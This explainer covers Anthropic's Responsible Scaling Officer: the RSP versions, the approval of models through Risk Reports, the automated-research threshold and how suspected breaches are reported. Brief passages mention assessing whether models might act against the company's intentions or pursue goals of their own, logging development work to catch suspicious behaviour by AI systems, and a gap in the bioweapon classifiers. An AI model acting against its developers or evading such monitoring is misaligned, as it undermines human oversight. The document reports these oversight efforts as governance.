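# Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer: the role and its holders

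## What the officer does and who has held the post

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic created the post together with the policy in September 2023. Sam McCandlish held it first, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. Both are co-founders who did the work alongside another senior job at the company. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, jointly approve the risk assessments behind Anthropic's decisions to develop and release models. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, checks contracts against it and receives reports that someone may have broken it.

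### The policy and the bodies above the officer

The RSP is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk from its AI models. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The company wrote the policy with advice from ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, frameworks of this kind later served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times, and version 3.4, in force since July 2026, appears to be the latest.

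An AI Safety Level (ASL) is a numbered set of safeguards, stricter as the number rises. Anthropic modelled ASLs loosely on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-2 security should keep out most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 security should also make it unlikely that criminal or terrorist groups could steal a model, and ASL-3 adds stronger barriers to misuse. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. For example, under version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), a model needs ASL-3 once it can give significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to people who have only a basic technical education. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still sets thresholds but uses ASLs only as labels for the safeguards Anthropic already has. For more capable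 future models, it sets out what a developer would have to argue to show that the risk is low, and no longer fixes a list of controls in advance.

Two bodies oversee the officer's work. Anthropic's board of directors (the Board) approves every change to the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees separate from management. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before its public share sale, describes the trustees as people with no financial stake in the company, whose fields range from AI safety and national security to social enterprise. The LTBT holds its own class of shares, which generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, so much of its power over the RSP is indirect. Since April 2026 it has also had the right to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, the company-wide risk assessment that Anthropic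 publishes every three to six months. Anthropic needs the LTBT's approval of the reviewers.

### How the duties changed

Anthropic first described the post in one short paragraph of version 1.0 of the RSP. The officer had to ensure that the company carried out its commitments properly and report on this to the Board and the LTBT each quarter, explicitly noting any deficiencies. The officer had to report substantial failures sooner. In the same list of commitments, Anthropic promised to check its distribution contracts, keep its finances ready for a pause in training and set up a channel for noncompliance reports (formal reports by staff that the company may have broken the RSP), but it did not assign any of these tasks to the officer. Version 2.0 made the officer responsible for contracts, resources and noncompliance reports, and added the power to approve decisions about models.

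| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General responsibility | Ensure proper execution of the commitments | Reduce catastrophic risk, mainly through a well-designed and well-implemented policy | Implement the policy |
| Policy changes | Not assigned to the officer | Propose updates to the Board | Propose updates |
| Models | Not assigned to the officer | Approve training or deployment decisions, using capability and safeguard assessments | Approve development or deployment decisions, using risk assessments |
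| Contracts | Not assigned to the officer | Review major contracts, defined as deployment partnerships | Review major contracts, with deployment partnerships as an example |
| Implementation | Report each quarter to the Board and LTBT | Oversee it, and see that it has enough resources | As in version 2.0 |
| Noncompliance reports | Not assigned to the officer | Receive and address them | As in version 2.0 |
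| Serious failures | Tell the Board and LTBT without waiting for the quarterly report | Promptly notify the Board | A duty of the company |
| Interpretation | Not assigned to the officer | Make judgment calls | As in version 2.0 |

Anthropic's general description of the job is narrower now than in 2024. In version 2.0, Anthropic made the officer "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk". In version 3.4, the officer is responsible for implementing the policy. An officer who faithfully carried out a weak policy would therefore meet the 2026 description but not the 2024 one. This difference should not be overstated, because the officer can still propose changes and Anthropic states in both versions that the list of duties is not exhaustive.

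The change to notification probably matters more in practice. Under version 2.0, the officer personally had to tell the Board promptly about any noncompliance that posed a material risk. Under version 3.4, Anthropic promises to do so once it has determined that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. One advantage is that the notice no longer depends on a person whose own conduct may be in question. The Board should also hear about more cases, because the company must now give it quarterly updates on all reports of potential noncompliance, substantiated or not. The officer's regular updates under version 2.0 covered substantial cases and overall trends. The disadvantage is that no named person is responsible if the company fails to notify the Board.

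Anthropic's changelog lists no change to the officer's duties in versions 2.1 and 2.2, or in versions 3.1 to 3.4. The current wording therefore most likely dates from version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026.

Some of the officer's powers never appeared in the lists of duties. Under version 2.0, a model needed a full assessment if it had grown notably more capable, which in practice meant a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements after training. The officer could also order a full assessment, at their discretion, for a model that met neither test. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the officer and the CEO could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Both powers ended when the procedures they belonged to were removed.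 Under a new power in version 3.4, the officer can judge that the redactions in a published Risk Report would stop an outside reader from meaningfully assessing its conclusions. The report then counts as "significantly redacted", and Anthropic must obtain an external review if it covers a model able to automate AI research. The CEO, the Board and the LTBT can each make the same judgment.

Anthropic presented the longer list of duties in version 2.0 as one of several improvements in accountability. *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a commentary on a recorded talk among the company's leaders, quotes those improvements but still describes the new policy as mostly just "more flexible and nuanced", Anthropic's own phrase.

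### The six duties in practice

Under the RSP, the officer and the CEO propose changes to the policy, which take effect only if the Board approves them. Changes have been frequent lately. Anthropic issued five versions between late February and early July 2026, whereas version 1.0 lasted nearly thirteen months. The July update changed who can read unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic had previously promised to share them with all staff who hold its regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give the rest of the regular-clearance staff a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said that some information is material to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share that widely as its workforce grows.

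Anthropic now approves development and deployment mainly through Risk Reports. Subject experts at the company draft each report, and the CEO and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models as a result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, for example, contains a long argument about whether models such as Mythos 5 might act against the company's intentions in high-stakes settings.

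The officer reviews contracts because other companies also distribute Claude, and a distributor with weaker safeguards could undo the precautions that Anthropic takes on its own products. Version 1.0 gives the clearest criteria for this review. It required a distribution contract to be compatible with the ASL system and to bind the partner to safety measures, such as those for security, that were the same as or similar to Anthropic's own. Version 3.4 changed "i.e." to "e.g." before "deployment partnerships", which suggests that the review now covers other kinds of major contract as well, though Anthropic does not name any.

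The officer's duty to secure resources includes noticing staffing gaps early enough for hiring to close them. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*, delivered in November 2023, the CEO said that the teams for security, trust and safety, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) had all had to greatly increase their hiring. Without that, Anthropic would have had little chance of having ASL-3 safeguards ready by the time its models needed them. The same duty now applies to the ambitious security research projects that Anthropic has promised to fund and complete as part of its plan for models that can automate research.

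An employee who believes, for example, that a safety test ran late can report it to the officer, by name or anonymously. Version 3.4 also gives staff a choice of other recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer. That wording suggests that Anthropic expects the officer to be senior enough for some executives to report to them, although formally the RSO need only be "a designated member of staff".

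An example from the policy's first year shows why the duty of interpretation matters. Version 1.0 contained placeholder tasks for testing how well a model could act on its own, and staff replaced them with tasks they considered a better test. The policy could be read in two ways, so somebody had to decide whether it allowed this change or required Anthropic to update the policy first, which would have needed the Board's approval.

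In a footnote to version 2.0, Anthropic said that where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgment of the officer or the CEO and aim to clear up the ambiguity in the next update. The footnote did not specify what would happen if the two disagreed, or who would decide whether an ambiguity was unintentional. In version 3.4 the officer still makes judgment calls on interpretation, but Anthropic has removed the footnote, including the stated aim of fixing ambiguities at the next update. The company has still fixed some of them. Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that its threshold for automated AI research could refer to doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Within six weeks, Anthropic published version 3.1 and specified that it meant the rate of progress.

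### McCandlish, Kaplan and the supporting staff

There is little public record of McCandlish acting as officer. Anthropic did not name the holder in version 1.0. McCandlish spoke for the policy at its launch in an interview for VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*, where the reporter introduced him as a co-founder. About six weeks later, Amodei told the UK summit that Anthropic already had an officer who was responsible for compliance and reported to the LTBT, but he did not name the officer. The clearest evidence is from the end of McCandlish's term. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published on 15 October, stated that McCandlish, by then also Chief Technology Officer, had held the role over the previous year and had overseen the policy's initial implementation.

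The same day Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the policy during that year. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

- Staff finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- They changed the autonomy tests without updating the policy.
- Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering.
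- In one domain, staff had not explicitly designed the evaluations to leave the safety margin that version 1.0 called for, under which a warning should come well before a model becomes dangerous.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better process for tracking compliance. The second conclusion directly concerns the officer, whose main task under version 1.0 was to know whether the company was keeping its commitments. The third shortfall seems more serious than a three-day delay, because a test that fails to draw out a model's full ability can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic disclosed that weakness in its internal report on the model's capabilities and considered a substantial underestimate unlikely.

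Anthropic gave no explicit reason for replacing McCandlish. It wrote that he would continue to focus on his duties as Chief Technology Officer, and it announced the change alongside plans to scale up the work of implementing the RSP. This suggests that the role had grown and that his other job left too little time for it, though Anthropic did not say so. His successor, Kaplan, also had another job. He was Anthropic's Chief Science Officer when he took over and had held that title since at least December 2023, when he submitted written evidence to a US Senate forum on AI risk (Kaplan 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). The RSP does not require the officer to work on the policy full time.

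No public document from late 2026 seems to confirm that Kaplan is still the officer. Version 3.4 of the policy contains the title without a name, so its text would not show a change of holder.

Other people do much of the daily work. When Kaplan took over, Anthropic advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams needed to develop the policy further and comply with it. It listed several of these teams at the time. The Frontier Red Team worked out how a model might cause harm and tested whether it had the abilities to do so. Trust & Safety built the safeguards for released models, and Security and Compliance protected the models from theft. Alignment Science developed stronger safety measures, looked for signs that a model might pursue goals of its own, and ran an internal stress-testing programme for alignment (how well a model's aims match what its developers intend).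 A dedicated RSP Team drafted the policy, checked that the company was following it and organised the work across departments. Anthropic does not appear to have announced whether it hired a Head of Responsible Scaling, or who reports to the officer today.

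## How model decisions pass through the officer

Under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of the RSP, the officer and the CEO decided on one model at a time. Since version 3.0 they have mainly approved Risk Reports, each of which covers all of Anthropic's released models and some internal ones. Anthropic used to promise to inform the Board and the LTBT before it went ahead with a model, but it now promises to inform them promptly after the two executives approve a report.

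### Decisions on single models, 2024 to early 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the older procedure. When a model needed a full assessment, staff had to show that it was unlikely to reach any capability threshold. They mapped how someone might use it to cause a catastrophe and tested whether it had the necessary skills. They also had to make a serious attempt to draw out its full ability, using versions without the safety training that might hide it. They then had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. Anthropic aimed to finish the testing and reach a decision within about a month.

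Staff then wrote a Capability Report, in which they argued that the thresholds were still far enough away and made a recommendation about deployment. The CEO and the officer made what Anthropic called the "ultimate determination". If they chose to deploy the model, they first had to share their decision, the report and any feedback with the Board and the LTBT. The RSP did not require either body to agree, though the Board could presumably still have stepped in, since the CEO answers to it.

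If staff could not show that a model was below a threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. Staff then had to write a Safeguards Report arguing that the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and worked, and check that the model did not need ASL-4. The same two executives decided whether the safeguards were good enough, and had to approve them again at least once a year. If the safeguards fell short and no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

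One weakness was that comments on these reports could arrive after the decision, because Anthropic generally collected them to improve its future methods. For high-stakes issues, though, the CEO and the officer would "likely" ask for comments before deciding.

In a footnote, Anthropic also gave the officer a power the CEO did not share. If a model was barely below a threshold, the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until ASL-3 safeguards were ready. This is probably the closest the policy came to letting the officer slow development alone.

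### ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Opus 4 showed enough improvement in tests that Anthropic could no longer do so. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but under the RSP the uncertainty was reason enough to upgrade. It called the step precautionary and provisional. It ruled out a need for ASL-4 and released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

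The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI systems that block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic later disclosed a gap in the classifiers' coverage, which The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Kaplan was the officer at the time. Under the RSP, he and Amodei had to decide both that Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold and that the safeguards were sufficient. He also defended the decision in an interview with TIME, which introduced him as Anthropic's chief scientist. He said the model had done better than its predecessors at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. There appears to be no public record of what he recommended inside the company or whether he and Amodei ever disagreed about it.

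Version 2.2 of the RSP took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, and its one listed change narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get around a model's safeguards than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. The argument seems reasonable for this threat. But the CEO and the officer also propose changes to the RSP, so they helped narrow the standard shortly before they had to judge whether Anthropic met it. The main check was the Board's approval of the change.

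### Risk Reports and their exceptions

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the experts who draft a Risk Report collect criticism of it from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The CEO and the officer receive the draft with the criticism and decide whether to approve the report. They then promptly share the report, their decisions and the internal feedback with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

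This improves on the old procedure because the two executives now always see internal criticism before they decide. But it is also weaker, because the Board and the LTBT no longer have a guaranteed chance to object before Anthropic acts.

Risk Reports also do not coincide with product launches. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between two reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the RSP sets out no approval steps for it. The officer still has a general duty to approve relevant decisions, but an outsider cannot tell from the policy what evidence the officer must see before such a launch, or when. For important models that Anthropic uses only internally, the next Risk Report must explain how the company made any decisions in the meantime and whether those decisions still look reasonable.

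The approval of the CEO and the officer is not enough when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk already posed by other developers' models. In that case the Board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, the report must also:

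- compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors
- explain what the comparison contributed to the decision
- set out the benefits of continuing
- describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The exception covers the argument that a company under commercial pressure would find most tempting, since the company could use it to justify releasing a dangerous model as long as others were doing the same. It also gives the LTBT its strongest power in the RSP. Version 2.2 covered the same situation in a footnote to the rule on policy changes, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic only had to consult the LTBT, as with any policy change. The new rule is weakened because Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role",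 and if the CEO and the officer do, they decide whether they need anyone else's permission.

Since version 3.2, the LTBT has had the right to request a public or private external review of all or part of a Risk Report. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff, and they should not depend entirely on work from AI companies. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the Board and the LTBT, and asks for their public comments within 30 days. A review on this timetable comes after the CEO and the officer have decided, so it can embarrass the company but cannot by itself hold back a model. Anthropic has said it will try to have reviews finished before the Board and the LTBT consider the report. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the LTBT had not requested a review of the August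 2026 report.

### Whom the officer answers to

The RSP gives the officer information to pass upward, and version 3.4 also requires the company as a whole to brief the LTBT regularly. But neither that version nor version 1.0 contains a rule on who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them, or whom they report to from day to day. Kaplan is also Chief Science Officer, and in that post he would normally report to the CEO. If he does at Anthropic, he shares the officer's most important decisions with his own boss.

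On the cover of its October 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic names Dario Amodei as a director and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, as chair of the Board. It does not name Kaplan there, so it is unclear whether he has a seat. As a co-founder, he is one of the seven people whose jointly owned company holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the LTBT does not choose. Kaplan therefore has a say in choosing a minority of the Board that oversees him, while the LTBT can choose the majority.

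The RSP also has no rule for a disagreement between the CEO and the officer. The natural reading is that both must approve a Risk Report, which would give the officer a veto. Anthropic has not called this a veto, and it has not said how the officer could take a dispute to the Board. An officer who refused to approve a report could still tell the directors, and the refusal would be hard to hide from the many staff who work on these reports. However, this protection depends more on who the officer is than on any formal procedure.

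### The threshold for automated AI research

The most difficult decision under the new procedure concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects overall AI capabilities to progress at twice the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Anthropic compares this progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold increase in effective scale, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase.

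Anthropic revised this threshold on 8 July 2026, one week before the August Risk Report's cutoff date for models. It explained that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Other factors might then keep cancelling out AI's contribution, and there would be less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. As in May 2025, the CEO and the officer helped change a test shortly before applying it. The revision probably did not decide the outcome this time, because the later dispute was about whether overall progress had in fact doubled.

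Anthropic published the report on 14 August. Under the RSP, Amodei and the officer had to approve it. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. On automated research, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

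The private version was less certain, as the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which had access to this version, calculated from one of Anthropic's own indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference matters because the threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic merely expects. A company whose progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 and was still accelerating would have to explain why it did not expect to reach two.

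METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR therefore mainly disputed Anthropic's reading of its own warning sign, not its conclusion about immediate danger. This was METR's second criticism of this part of a Risk Report. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic then planned changes to the public version. The officer was supposed to have checked both reports for adequacy.

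METR had unusually good access in November. Its October review of the August report's misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, though it made no redactions. The November work also drew on extensive private data, but the public saw little of it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers.

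METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution to the research. The estimate is very uncertain, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Some readers thought the estimate settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, quoted Anthropic's statement in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that she thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

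On 10 November, Anthropic changed its position, stating in an amended S-1 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This is close to METR's view of where the company stood in November. Anthropic did not concede in that statement that the August report was wrong, or explain what part the officer had played in the decision.

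### What the threshold requires, and the November pause

If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, the model counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic's clearest new duty is to get an external review of any significantly redacted Risk Report that covers it. Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. Given how much Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, the next report, due by mid-February 2027, may well count as significantly redacted.

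This duty applies to a particular model that has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its expectations about future models, so it is unclear whether the duty applies yet. Deciding whether any existing model counts as highly capable is the kind of judgment call that is part of the officer's job. A narrow reading would postpone the mandatory review until a later model arrives.

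The officer must also ensure that Anthropic funds and carries out its plans for this level of ability. Besides the security research projects, the company plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work to detect suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their inner workings, and to get better at bypassing its own safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further and include security against the best-resourced state attackers, but Anthropic does not promise to meet them unilaterally.

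Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must match their level of risk reduction or wait until it can. The officer would presumably help judge whether either situation applied. Both conditions are demanding, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are met.

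On 30 November, Amodei announced anyway that Anthropic would delay the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next Claude model from November to January. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei allowed for a longer delay if safety and security had not progressed enough by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

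News coverage differs on what Anthropic paused. CNN's Lisa Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while the Associated Press described a delay in training. Delaying training would normally delay release too, but a pause on releases could affect models Anthropic has already trained.

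The RSP does not seem to have required the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called the company's steps voluntary and unilateral, and presented them as first steps towards rules that he wants governments to adopt. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no particular security incident had prompted the delay, and that the aim was to hold Anthropic "to a higher standard of safety". In the RSP, Anthropic does say that it would strongly consider pausing even where its specific commitments do not apply. The officer's general duty to approve development decisions would also cover a change to the training schedule. But Amodei announced the pause in an essay on his own website, and any part Kaplan played in it does not appear to be public.

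## How suspected breaches are reported and investigated

In version 1.0 of the RSP, Anthropic promised a policy for reporting noncompliance, but only "as part of reaching ASL-3", a level it first activated in May 2025. The policy had to allow anonymous feedback and include "an appropriate reporting chain". Anthropic did not say who would receive the reports, who would investigate them or whether it would protect the people who made them.

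Anthropic answered most of these questions in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, seven months before it activated ASL-3. Staff could anonymously notify the officer of a possible breach. Anthropic also promised to protect them from retaliation and to create a way to escalate reports about the officer to at least one Board member. In a footnote, it promised separate ways for staff to raise wider concerns, such as the overall risk of its models or difficulties implementing the policy.

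Two of the 2024 promises have since become weaker. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to investigate any "reported or otherwise identified" potential breach. Under version 3.4, it promises an investigation when it receives a report, so the written duty no longer clearly covers problems that staff notice and fix without reporting. Anthropic also promised in 2024 to release information periodically about internal reports. In version 3.4, it says only that it "may" give public notice of a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

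### The internal reporting policy

Anthropic kept the full internal policy private until late 2025. That year, it responded to the *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey*, a questionnaire the Future of Life Institute used to grade AI companies on safety. Anthropic answered a question about its whistleblowing policy by pointing to its online transparency hub and said it expected to share more soon. It published the policy in December, revised it internally in February 2026 and posted the revised version on 24 March. Anthropic said the revision expanded the reporting channels, let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations and brought the policy into line with version 3.0 of the RSP.

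An employee who is unsure whether something is a breach can first ask about it informally. An informal question does not count as a report, so the duties to investigate it, document it and tell the Board presumably do not apply. This informal option is useful because many such questions will turn out to be misunderstandings, but a serious concern raised this way could fail to reach the Board unless the employee then files a report.

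Employees can file a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. Anthropic's Integrity & Compliance team sorts the reports, and the officer then investigates by default. An officer would find it harder to ignore a report because another team sees it first. The Board receives updates on these reports, as the RSP requires, but the LTBT has no guaranteed role.

Version 3.4 of the RSP sets no specific deadlines, only the word "promptly". For comparison, under the strictest option in the Future of Life Institute's survey, a company acknowledges a report within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses these deadlines, the employee may take the matter to company leadership or a regulator.

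The internal policy forbids retaliation against people who make reports. In the RSP, Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Anyone offered such an agreement must be free to disclose that the clause exists. This protects people who have lost faith in the internal process, but it does not allow them to publish confidential information.

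### A skipped evaluation, reported twice

Suppose an engineer discovers that colleagues skipped a planned evaluation of a new model and reports it through the hotline. The Integrity & Compliance team passes the report to the officer, who checks the records and agrees that skipping the evaluation broke the policy. Anthropic must then take corrective action, perhaps by running the evaluation late, and document its findings. If the missing evaluation created a material safety risk, the company must tell the Board promptly. Otherwise the Board learns of the report in the next quarterly update, as it would if the officer had found no breach.

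Even this simple case depends heavily on the officer's judgment. Risk Reports must include evaluation results for the models they cover, but Anthropic no longer fixes in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. So the officer could accept all the engineer's facts and still conclude that the policy did not require this test. The hotline may also give the engineer little real anonymity if only a few people knew about the plan.

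Now suppose she learns that the officer personally approved skipping the evaluation, and she files a second report about that. Anthropic has described the route for such a report in four documents:

| Document | Who receives a report about the officer |
|---|---|
| RSP version 2.0 (October 2024) | One or more Board members, through an escalation process |
| Internal policy, first published version (December 2025) | The president of Anthropic |
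| Internal policy, revised version (February 2026) | Another senior leader; names redacted in the public copy |
| RSP version 3.4 (July 2026) | At least one Board member |

The internal policy and version 3.4 are consistent if the senior leader is a director. Daniela Amodei, the president, is on the Board, so a report to her would satisfy the RSP. If Anthropic has since chosen someone outside the Board, it must also send the report to a director. Outsiders cannot tell which applies because of the redaction. The difference probably does not come from a later change to the RSP. Anthropic aligned the internal policy with version 3.0, and its changelog records no change to the reporting rules after that version.

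The rule in version 3.4 would not guarantee an independent investigation even if Anthropic followed it exactly. It covers who receives the report but not who investigates it, and it does not expressly exclude the officer. It also allows the one Board member to be Dario Amodei, who makes the biggest decisions about models jointly with the officer, so the report could go to a director who had himself agreed to skip the evaluation. Sending it to the president would only partly solve this, because she is his sister. It would be safer to require that the recipient be a director who had no part in the decision.

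The engineer might also not know about the officer's role when she files her first report. The report would then go to the officer by default, unless the Integrity & Compliance team noticed the conflict.

### What California law requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, makes some of these protections law. It requires large AI developers to provide a reasonable internal process through which certain employees can anonymously report dangers. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it may leave out any whom the employee has accused. The law bans retaliation for these internal reports and for reports to the state attorney general or federal authorities.

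The legal protection is narrower than Anthropic's policy. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53.

A breach of the RSP is not automatically a violation of SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet that requirement. If only the RSP required the skipped evaluation, the engineer might have to rely on the company's own promise not to retaliate. If SB 53 did cover her report, it would entitle her to monthly updates, whereas version 3.4 of the RSP does not promise to update people who make reports.

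### The lapses disclosed in 2024

Anthropic said it found the four shortfalls it disclosed in October 2024 through a review of its first year under the RSP, and did not mention any staff reports. It responded to three of the shortfalls at least partly by changing the rules.

Anthropic said staff had used the three-day delay to improve their methods. It extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The altered autonomy tasks were meant to test whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic also clarified whether changing the tasks needed a policy update.

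The missing safety margin was a sixfold buffer in effective compute. Version 1.0 required Anthropic to evaluate a model after every fourfold increase, and Anthropic aimed to design evaluations that would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model that barely passed one evaluation could then grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level. Anthropic said its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. Version 2.0 replaced the fixed number with a general requirement to estimate how much models might improve.

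The fourth lapse was weak elicitation. The testing left out some techniques, including best-of-N, in which testers take the best of several attempts. Anthropic changed its practice and said it was now tracking such gaps systematically.

The rule changes were defensible, since a rushed evaluation can be less useful than a late one. But they make it harder to compare compliance over time. An evaluation finished three days after the old deadline would have been almost three months early under the new one, so fewer breaches after 2024 would not necessarily mean staff had become more careful.

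### Contractor traffic without biological classifiers

The most serious publicly known lapse concerns the contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its blocking classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors could not reliably have screened out even less sophisticated attackers. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

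The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges to reviewers. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every human message from the period, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

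Anthropic considered it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but it raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained unknown. The February report had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists, calls the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

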